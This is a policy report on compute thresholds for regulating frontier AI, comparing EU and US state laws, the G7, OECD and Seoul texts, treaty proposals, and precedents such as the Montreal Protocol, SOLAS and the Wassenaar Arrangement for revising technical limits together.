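
CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary texts and found four duties in all of them: having a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. It calls this an emerging consensus. The EU and the three states also require incident reports. The texts differ much more in scope, including which models and harms they cover.

Similar duties can still produce weak safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades leading companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached. But it judged them to have "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

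Companies' interests probably explain much of the pattern. A company can reuse its documents when two governments impose the same duties, and it has fewer models to document when a government sets a high compute threshold. Most companies therefore have reason to want matching duties, but little reason to want American states to adopt the EU's lower threshold. State lawmakers who worried about burdening companies could copy both California's duties and its 10^26 threshold.

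Anthropic is an exception, because it has asked Congress for a threshold of 10^25. It has signed the EU's Code and sells in Europe, so it already has duties there for models above that level. A matching American rule would therefore add less work for Anthropic than for a large rival with no European customers. Bradford expects EU rules to enter foreign law through this kind of pressure from companies. However, Anthropic justifies the number by the compute needed to train a potentially dangerous model and does not cite EU law.

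## Why do the G7, OECD and Seoul texts contain no number?

Four voluntary international texts from 2023 to 2025 address developers of the most advanced AI models, and none contains a compute figure. No negotiator appears to have explained the omission publicly, so every explanation is an inference from the wording, the dates and later consultations. The best-supported one is that companies wanted to set their own limits based on what models can do. It fits the Seoul commitments well but the G7 code poorly.

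### What the texts say instead

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies in which the EU also takes part, published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code offers guidance to developers of "the most advanced AI systems". It calls for eleven actions, such as testing systems before release and protecting model weights. It lists risks as specific as models that copy themselves, but it does not specify how advanced a system has to be for the guidance to apply.

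In February 2025 the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, turned the code into a questionnaire for companies, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. Its 39 questions cover how a company classifies risks, who can access its model weights and whether it shares incident reports. None covers how much computing went into a model.

The other two texts come from a summit that South Korea and the UK hosted in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the first, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" in almost the same words but adds its 10^25 presumption. The Seoul commitments leave each company to make the comparison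 itself.

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the second text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It does not define frontier AI. It says governments plan to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Its criteria for assessing risk include a model's capabilities, its safeguards, where people use it and how many people it reaches. Compute could be considered only under "other relevant risk factors".

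| Text | Words in place of a number | Who decides which models count | Does it set a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, 2023 | "most advanced AI systems" | The developer | No |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Matching or exceeding the most advanced models | The developer | Each company sets its own |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | "frontier AI models or systems" | Nobody named | Promises proposals |
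| OECD questionnaire, 2025 | "advanced AI systems" | The organisation that reports | No |

### The thresholds that companies set

The Seoul commitments use the word "threshold" for a level of risk rather than an amount of compute. Each company agrees to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless it added adequate safeguards, to explain how it chose that point, and to give examples. If it cannot keep the risk below the threshold, it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. This is stricter than any requirement in the compute laws now in force, but no government can enforce the Seoul text itself.

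Most companies have used capability thresholds. A company starts with a threat model, a description of how someone could use AI to cause harm. It then decides which ability would make that harm much easier, tests for the ability, and prepares safeguards for a model that has it. OpenAI's voluntary framework of April 2025, for instance, put one threshold at a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. An uplift study can test for this by comparing how well people do a related task with and without the model.

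Ministers could have used both a compute threshold and a capability threshold. A compute threshold determines which developers have any obligations, and a capability threshold determines when a developer that is already testing its models has to do more. Under the Seoul text, a company that does not consider its model frontier AI has no reason to run the tests, so its capability thresholds never apply.

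Capability and compute thresholds can also classify the same model differently. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 FLOP, so an outsider could not have said whether it was above 10^26.

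Company thresholds depend heavily on the company's judgement. The Seoul text allows two developers with equally dangerous models to set different limits. Under it, developers should take input as appropriate from their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered. Kenya signed the ministerial statement, but the text gives it no say over an American company whose model Kenyans use.

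### Five explanations, and a simpler one

The table grades each explanation separately for the G7 code and the Seoul texts, because they had different drafters and were issued seven months apart.

| Explanation | G7 code | Seoul texts |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary texts need wide assent | Plausible, indirect evidence | Plausible, indirect evidence |
| Members had already chosen different numbers | Contradicted by the dates | Possible, no direct evidence |
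| A fixed number ages | Some support in the text | Some support in the text |
| Companies preferred capability measures | Little evidence | Fairly strong for the company commitments |
| Some states have no frontier developers | Very weak | Weak |
| A number had no job to do | Good fit | Partial fit |

The G7 wanted other countries to join, but the wish for wide agreement does not adequately explain the missing number. The G7 code does say that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to carrying it out, and by May 2024, 49 countries and regions supported the process, according to CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*. The questionnaire was also meant to be "widely accepted", according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The G7 members drafted it with the OECD and experts from business, universities and civil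 society, then tested it with 20 organisations in ten countries. Vague wording makes agreement easier, but the same drafters agreed on a detailed list of risks and actions, and a number in a voluntary code would have placed very little burden on a reluctant member.

The difference between the US and EU thresholds almost certainly does not explain why the G7 code contains no number, although that explanation sounds the most natural today. No G7 member had a number in force during the negotiations. VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* reported that the code came out on the same day as President Biden's executive order, while the EU was still finishing its Act. American officials presumably knew that 10^26 was coming, but the EU did not settle on 10^25 until that December.

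The EU and US compute thresholds both existed by the Seoul summit, and EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on the day the companies signed their commitments. There is no record that anyone proposed a shared compute figure for the ministerial statement, which the EU and the United States both joined. Such a figure would have conflicted with at least one of their thresholds.

One possible reason is that a number would become outdated. The G7 code describes itself as a "living document" that will be updated to keep up with the technology. CSIS's paper infers that the open wording "likely reflects a desire to adapt to future advancements", but quotes no negotiator in support. The worry was reasonable. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run now uses about 24 times as much compute as that of GPT-4, the leading model when the G7 published its code. The code's phrase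 "most advanced" has needed no update since. However, the drafters expected to revise the code, so they could have included a number and revised that too.

Companies' preferences may help explain why the Seoul commitments contain no number. CSIS thinks the commitments were probably negotiated with AI companies in the weeks before the summit, and that companies prefer to decide for themselves. Several signatories had already published frameworks based on capabilities, so the commitments asked them for something they were already doing.

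Survey evidence from a few months after Seoul is consistent with this. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One statement was that compute thresholds should identify systems for closer inspection. Respondents from companies leaned slightly against it, at −0.17, and everyone else leaned in favour, at 0.79. Only about a fifth of those who gave their sector worked for companies, perhaps 25 people, so the gap is suggestive at best.

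Experts across all sectors, not only those at companies, preferred capability thresholds to compute thresholds, giving them average scores of 1.13 and 0.28 respectively. Company respondents were also less supportive than others of telling a public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). They may have objected to outside scrutiny as much as to compute thresholds.

A lack of domestic developers probably doesn't explain the missing number. Of the 27 countries behind the Seoul ministerial statement, only the United States, France and Saudi Arabia had a developer on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, but a country without one has little reason to oppose a threshold that burdens only foreign companies. South Korea, which co-hosted the summit, had none on the list and later put 10^26 in its own rules.

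A simpler explanation, that the text did not need a threshold, may account for more of the G7 case than the other five. A law needs a threshold to define who can be fined, but the G7 code imposes no fines and invites anyone to follow it. Its drafters also started from broader worries than catastrophic misuse. Slides from Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI, 2025) list the concerns in the OECD report behind the code, including disinformation, privacy and intellectual property. Small models can cause these problems too, so a compute threshold would have been a strange way to select systems. This explanation fits the Seoul commitments less well, because they apply only to frontier AI and so needed a way to identify it.

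### What became of the promise to set thresholds

The ministers at Seoul promised to go further than company thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that companies would set the limits beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together on where risks become severe. China took part in the summit but is not among the signatories. National leaders, who had met online the day before, were more cautious, and their declaration from the AI Seoul Summit only "note[s]" the company commitments.

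The OECD, which did most of the preparatory work, opened its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* two months after Seoul. The consultation set the EU and US numbers side by side, reported the criticism that such figures are "somewhat arbitrary", and said some policy documents treat compute as a stand-in until governments can measure capabilities directly. Of the 45 people who responded, 25 called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, 14 worried that the numbers would go out of date, and 26 said compute thresholds should be used alongside other kinds of threshold. One asked for global harmonisation.

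The expert survey shows why a common number was hard to derive. Experts agreed that thresholds should be internationally harmonised (1.14) but disagreed with having a single compute threshold (−0.53). Governments could satisfy both views by sharing several tiers, but having at least two compute tiers scored only 0.24, and 13.7% of respondents said they did not know. Experts disagreed most strongly with thresholds set solely by AI companies (−1.43). The Seoul commitments come close to this, although companies are supposed to consult others.

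No shared threshold was ready for the Paris summit. The OECD and the UK's institute held a session on thresholds on 7 February 2025, a few days before it began. According to the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), the speakers included people from the EU AI Office, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK institute. None represented the American or Chinese government.

An OECD blog post about the session, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (not the 2024 paper of the same title, which argues against using compute as a ban), explains part of the difficulty of setting a number. American aviation rules put the acceptable chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators can work with this figure because they have long accident records and know what a plane is for. Frontier models are new and general-purpose, so nobody can estimate their risks nearly as well. Some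 participants replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began discussing thresholds. The post ends with open questions, including how to measure each kind of threshold and how to build consensus.

CSIS finds that later international summits turned from safety towards investment, sovereignty and adoption, and their names changed accordingly, from the AI Safety Summit in 2023 to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. The Paris declaration set no threshold, and the United States and the UK declined to sign it. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* describes a discussion at Delhi of how voluntary reporting can complement national policy, but the summit appears to have produced no common threshold.

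The G7's main step in 2026 was a new version of the questionnaire, which the OECD launched alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in May. G7 leaders do not appear to have set a threshold either. The UN has created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session is scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. The panel's mandate calls for "non-prescriptive" reports, so it could supply evidence for a threshold but is not meant to recommend one. Researchers have drafted treaties that include a numerical threshold, but no government has signed any of them.

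The national AI safety institutes have made more progress on testing. The ministers at Seoul asked them to share evaluation data and work on common testing guidelines, and an international network of institutes has since run joint tests. Governments would need common tests to compare companies' models before agreeing on a capability threshold, but they would still have to decide what score is too dangerous. The institutes also do not use compute to choose which companies' models to test. CSIS reports that the American institute has voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

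### What the omission cost and what it gained

The main drawback of leaving out a number is that nobody can say which developers should have joined but haven't. A model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP and released in December 2026 would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU. Under the G7 code, its developer could, without being clearly wrong, either describe it as one of the most advanced systems or point to Grok 4, which used about 17 times as much compute, and say that the code is meant for others.

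The OECD's questionnaire has no compute threshold to identify which companies should answer it. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that pledged to use the new version, which is also open to companies that only use AI. They include OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, a preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro. Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are not listed, although each has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. They may have reported in the first round or may do so later, but without a threshold, their absence is no more significant than any other organisation's.

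Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation submitting a report is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not verify the substance of the report. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) warns that people who mistake voluntary texts for law may believe they are better protected than they are. The Seoul commitments have a similar weakness. CSIS cites a tracker by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that grades how well companies have kept them. Anthropic got a B−, and the other leading laboratories got a C or worse.

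Leaving out a number also had advantages. China's Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments alongside American, Korean and Emirati companies, and probably not all of them would have accepted a compute figure taken from American or European law. The Seoul definition also covers any model that matches the most advanced ones, however little compute it took to train. California's definition of a frontier model, which requires more than 10^26 FLOP, excludes some of Anthropic's 2026 models that the company says advanced the frontier with less.

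California has since combined a compute threshold with capability thresholds that companies choose themselves. It can fine a large developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations for breaking the capability thresholds the developer set. This makes the Seoul commitment legally binding on those companies, though it remains voluntary for others.

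## Could governments agree on a shared threshold and revise it together?

Governments could probably agree on how to count training compute well before they agree on a single threshold. They have revised technical limits together before, in treaties on the ozone layer and shipping, and in an export-control arrangement that has raised its limit on computer speed at least seven times since 2005. Those increases are an imperfect guide, because governments may have to lower an AI threshold.

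### What has to match before the number

| Item | Difference today | A possible common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The EU counts floating-point operations; the American states count integer operations too | All operations, with a combined multiplication and addition counted as two |
| Counting rule | Private synthetic data counts in the EU and may not in California | Developers report each stage of computing separately |
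| Trigger | In the EU, when the provider knows the model will cross; in California, when training starts | When the developer commits chips to the run, with a correction if plans change |
| Exemptions | Revenue tests in the states, academic research in New York, partial relief for open models in the EU | Exemptions from duties, but not from a short notice |
| Report form | Each authority has its own | One form, with extra pages for local duties |

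The number should come last, since it settles little until these items match.

The unit needs care, as the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement discovered. These 42 states coordinate their controls on exports of weapons and of goods with military uses, and they used to rate computers in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula included calculations on short numbers, which cheap consumer chips had become good at. It therefore overstated their scientific performance by up to a factor of two. It also failed to separate clusters of ordinary chips from the specialised "vector" supercomputers that mattered more to national security.

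In December 2005 the members switched to a unit called the weighted teraflop. It counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers, and it multiplies the speed of vector machines by 0.9 and that of other machines by 0.3. The US then had to convert its other limits. For one of them, officials took Intel's 386, a 1980s chip close to the old limit, calculated its speed in the new unit and rounded up.

Compute thresholds for AI have the weakness that Wassenaar's members removed. They count an operation on short numbers the same as one on long numbers, so if developers moved from 8-bit to 4-bit training, their totals could double without any improvement in their models. An agreement should therefore say who can change how operations are counted, as well as who can change the threshold.

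Exemptions are politically harder to agree on because they protect particular companies. But a government can exempt a start-up from audits and still require a one-page notice of its compute. If it exempts the start-up from the notice too, other governments may never learn that the model exists.

### Three designs

| Design | What governments agree on | What each decides alone | A model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP |
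|---|---|---|---|
| One number, say 10^26 | Definition and number | Duties | Covered nowhere |
| Shared tiers, say 10^25 and 10^26 | Definition and both numbers | Duties in each tier | In the lower tier everywhere, with duties that vary |
| Shared definition | Unit, counting rule and form | Number and duties | Covered in the EU, not in California |

A single threshold is the simplest option for companies but the hardest for governments, because some of them would have to change their laws. If the EU and the American states all settled on 10^26, the EU would give up its presumption for most of the models it covers. If they settled on 10^25, the states would have to extend duties to developers they have not yet covered.

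Shared tiers would avoid that choice. California could require only a notice at 10^25 and keep its present duties at 10^26, while the EU kept its own rules at 10^25. A government could also attach no duty to a tier, which would make the agreement easy to sign but might make it worthless. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement similarly agree on a list of goods to control, but each decides alone whether to license a particular sale, according to the arrangement's *About Us* page.

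A shared definition would require the least from legislatures, and the other two designs need it anyway. It would not change which models each law covers, but it would let regulators in Brussels and Sacramento compare their figures. Shared tiers look like the best long-term design because they would give governments the same information about the same models without requiring them to agree politically.

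### Treaty proposals that name numbers

Researchers who want a treaty have been more willing than governments to propose a specific compute threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and found compute thresholds in four of them.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on cluster speed |
|---|---|---|---|
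| Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of a finished model | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above the equivalent of 16 H100 chips |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | None named | None named |
| Miotti and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 |
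| Aguirre (2025), *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, licence above 10^18 |

The bans differ by a factor of 1,000 because they have different aims. The largest known training run used about 5×10^26 FLOP, so a ban at 10^27 would leave every known model legal and stop only runs about twice that size or larger. A ban at 10^24 would immediately stop the development of leading models.

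A treaty meant to stop development for years needs a lower threshold than a reporting law does, mainly because algorithms keep improving. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP to train today. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, the pace cited earlier, the same model would take 10^26 FLOP after two and a half years, 10^25 after five and 10^24 after seven and a half. A ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP would therefore fail almost at once, while a ban at 10^24 would last seven and a half years. It might last longer, since banning large runs would probably slow research on algorithms too.

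Treaty drafters also want a wide margin because a treaty has failed at its only purpose if its ban misses a dangerous model, whereas a reporting law that misses one leaves the government without a document about it. Three of the four proposals start licensing or monitoring at a hundredth of the banned amount of compute, which would give inspectors time to notice a developer approaching the ban.

The limits on cluster speed serve the same purpose. At 40% utilisation, the largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues would permit would take almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, while the largest that Aguirre would permit would take nine and a half months.

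Low thresholds are much harder to enforce. At Heim and Koessler's rate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, a training run at 10^24 costs about $700,000 and one at 10^22 costs $7,000, which a university department could afford. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would be too small for satellites to find reliably, and it could exceed a 10^24 limit in about a month, though it would need roughly 80 years to exceed a 10^27 limit. A treaty with a low threshold would therefore depend on tracking chips from the factory onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible for new chips, because a handful of companies make them, but they estimate that on the order of a million existing chips may have no traceable owner.

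### How governments have revised limits together

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty through "adjustments", which need no ratification. According to the treaty text published by Japan's trade ministry, METI, the secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Members must try to reach consensus, but if they can't, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the adjustment.

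The treaty adds a second condition to the vote. At first, the majority had to include countries that accounted for at least half of all consumption of the chemicals. An amendment reproduced by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this with separate majorities of the developing countries that have special terms under the treaty and of the other members, so neither group can outvote the other.

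The result binds every member. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that adjustments take effect six months after official notice, unless the decision sets another date. For example, adjustments adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). A country that lost the vote had to comply or leave the treaty. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

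According to IMO, the UN's shipping agency, changes to early shipping conventions took effect only after a share of members, usually two thirds, had formally accepted them, which caused long delays. Under the newer method, called tacit acceptance, a change takes effect unless enough governments object. The EU's delegated acts work in much the same way.

Governments can amend SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, through the International Maritime Organization. As *Modern Maritime Law Volume 2* describes, a government can tell one of the agency's committees that a change is needed, and the agency circulates the text for at least six months. The safety committee then adopts it by a two-thirds majority. Under the article reproduced by the legal publisher i-law, governments have two years to object, or as little as one if the committee so decides. The change fails if more than a third of the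 governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later, except for governments that have objected.

The closest precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose limit also concerns computing. Its members meet once a year, usually in December, and decide everything by consensus. The US proposed a limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops in April 2005, and the members agreed to it that December. The limit has risen repeatedly since then, and each country has to put every change into its own law. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the dates for three of the changes in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014), a 2017 notice and *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023).

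| Members agreed | Limit, in weighted teraflops | In force in the US | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | 0.75 | April 2006 | 4 months |
| December 2013 | 8 | August 2014 | 8 months |
| December 2016 | 16 | September 2017 | 9 months |
| December 2021 | 70 | March 2023 | 15 months |

The American delay comes partly from a law that requires a report to Congress 60 days before a change. After the 2009 meeting, that report took 14 months to reach Congress, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

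The limit rose 93-fold in 16 years, or about 33% a year, as the members raised it to keep up with the market. In 2021 they raised it because ordinary database servers for banks and hospitals were about to exceed it, and they chose a level that would leave room for "a few years' growth".

Members reached consensus on these changes partly because each one relaxed a control, which suits exporters everywhere. New controls have been harder to agree on. Russia, a member, blocked controls on quantum computers, chip-making equipment and advanced computing chips. In September 2025 the European Commission added these items to the EU's own control list, as WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reported.

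| | Montreal Protocol | SOLAS | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | A member country | A member government, in committee | A member state |
| Who decides | Consensus, or two thirds with a majority in each group | Two thirds of the committee, then silence | Consensus of all 42 |
| Time from proposal to effect | About 14 months | Two to three years | About a year in 2005–06, often longer |
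| What a dissenting state can do | Comply or leave | Stay out of the change | Block it |

A compute threshold under Wassenaar's rules would be easy to raise and hard to lower. That may suit governments that want to limit the burden on companies. But if algorithms keep improving, dangerous models could be trained with less compute, and one member could block the reduction needed to cover them.

The Montreal procedure looks better, because it is the quickest of the three with a fixed timetable and a single country cannot stop it. Its double majority could also be adapted. One group could be the countries with a developer on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP (the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia), and the other could be everyone else. A change would need the support of three of the four countries in the first group, so the United States and China could block it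 together but not separately. Even so, either country might not join on those terms.

If the SOLAS tonnage rule were applied to AI chips instead of ships, the United States would probably have a veto and China would not. American companies probably own more than half of the world's leading chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures that attribute 1.12 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 5.5%, to China.

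### Rules that move the threshold automatically

Governments could avoid some of these votes by agreeing on a formula. Suppose they adopt a threshold of 5×10^25 FLOP in January 2027, a tenth of the largest known run, and algorithms keep becoming 2.5 times as efficient each year, the pace used above. The table shows the threshold after two years under three rules, both if the largest run grows threefold a year and if it doesn't grow at all. The last row shows how much compute a developer would then need to match a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP in January 2027.

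| Rule | January 2029, runs grow threefold a year | January 2029, runs do not grow |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 5×10^25 | 5×10^25 |
| Threefold increase every year | 4.5×10^26 | 4.5×10^26 |
| A tenth of the largest known run | 4.5×10^26 | 5×10^25 |
| *Compute needed for the January 2027 ability* | *8×10^24* | *8×10^24* |

If training runs grow, the fixed number covers more models each year, including many far behind the leaders, while the other two rules keep pace with the leaders. If runs stall, the yearly increase raises the threshold to 90% of the largest run, and almost every model falls below it. The tenth-of-the-largest rule avoids this because its threshold rises only when the largest run does.

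However, none of the three rules adjusts for better algorithms. Under any of them, a developer could later match the January 2027 model with 8×10^24 FLOP and have no duties. The fixed threshold would be about six times too high to cover the later model, and the threshold that rises each year would be almost 60 times too high.

The tenth-of-the-largest rule also lets a single company move the threshold. If a developer trained a model with 5×10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5×10^26 and exempt nearly all of its rivals' models, even any that were better. The rule also needs a reliable figure for the largest run, and most such figures are outside estimates. Correcting the estimate by a factor of three would move the threshold by the same factor.

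*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an expert panel use a broad set of capability tests to revise its compute limit. The panel would lower the limit when a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. For example, if a January 2027 model scored 60 and a developer matched that score two years later with only 8×10^24 FLOP, the panel would lower the limit to that figure. It might go further, perhaps to 4×10^24, because the paper recommends a substantial safety margin for imprecise tests.

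Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest a similar method for a different limit. They would require AI companies to devote a minimum share of their computing to serving customers and to safety research, and adjust the shares according to measured capabilities. They recommend measuring capabilities with a single index that includes some private tests, which would be harder for developers to train for.

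Tests would create two problems. A regulator learns a model's compute only if the developer reports it, and the developer of an 8×10^24 FLOP model wouldn't have to, because the model is below the threshold. Governments would therefore need a lower tier that requires only a simple notice, as in the shared-tiers design. Distilled models would also distort the results if the compute used to train the larger original isn't counted. The small copy would seem extraordinarily efficient, and the panel might lower the threshold far too much.

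Before choosing a formula, governments would have to decide what the threshold is for. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects it to rise over time so that it covers only a few leading systems. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to fall so that it keeps covering models with the same dangerous abilities. A government needs a rising threshold if it wants to monitor the leading companies, but a falling one if it is worried about a particular ability. With two tiers, governments could raise one threshold and lower the other.

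### Which governments might agree

The EU could probably join an agreement most easily. It can sign as a bloc, as it did in September 2024 with the Council of Europe's convention on AI, though that convention contains no compute threshold. It could also put an agreed threshold into law by delegated act, and France and Germany would probably welcome 10^26. The EU could easily adopt a counting rule shared with the American states, since the Commission can revise its counting guidelines alone.

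The US federal government is the main obstacle to a wider agreement, because it has no threshold of its own to negotiate from and the Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI. But domestic pressure for a federal law is growing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that each of the three leading developers has published a blueprint for one. According to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI's would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. That would probably make the federal threshold 10^26, while Anthropic wants 10^25. All three main proposals in Congress would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, giving the EU's AI Office a natural counterpart.

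Some people in the industry also want an agreement. Lifland and colleagues report that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. They suggest starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad later. A president could bring the United States into a non-binding arrangement like Wassenaar without a Senate vote.

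The Constitution bars American states from signing treaties, but they can write matching rules. California linked its carbon market with Québec's in 2014, and a federal judge upheld the arrangement in 2020 after the first Trump administration sued. California and the EU could adopt one reporting form and publish how each counts training compute. New York and Illinois might then use the same form, as they copied California's definitions, unless a federal law overrode the state rules first.

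China seems the least likely to join. Belfield wrote in 2024 that a draft of China's AI law used a compute threshold, but no such law is in force. Chinese developers would also reveal how much computing they manage under American chip controls, which American officials want to know. China could still copy the number without joining an agreement. China isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, yet Hong Kong, which runs its own trade controls, uses the arrangement's limit of 70 weighted teraflops and has amended its list six times since 2006, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department. But Hong Kong depends on foreign technology and trade, so it has reasons to conform that Beijing may not share.

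To persuade reluctant governments, Belfield proposes that an international agency certify each country's rules, and that countries without a certificate be unable to import advanced AI chips. This would be a strong incentive for most countries but a weaker one for the United States and China, the two that matter most, because American companies design the leading chips and China already faces restrictions on buying them.

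An agreement without China would still cover most of the developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, since eight of the twelve are American or French. The EU's rules also already cover Chinese models sold in Europe.
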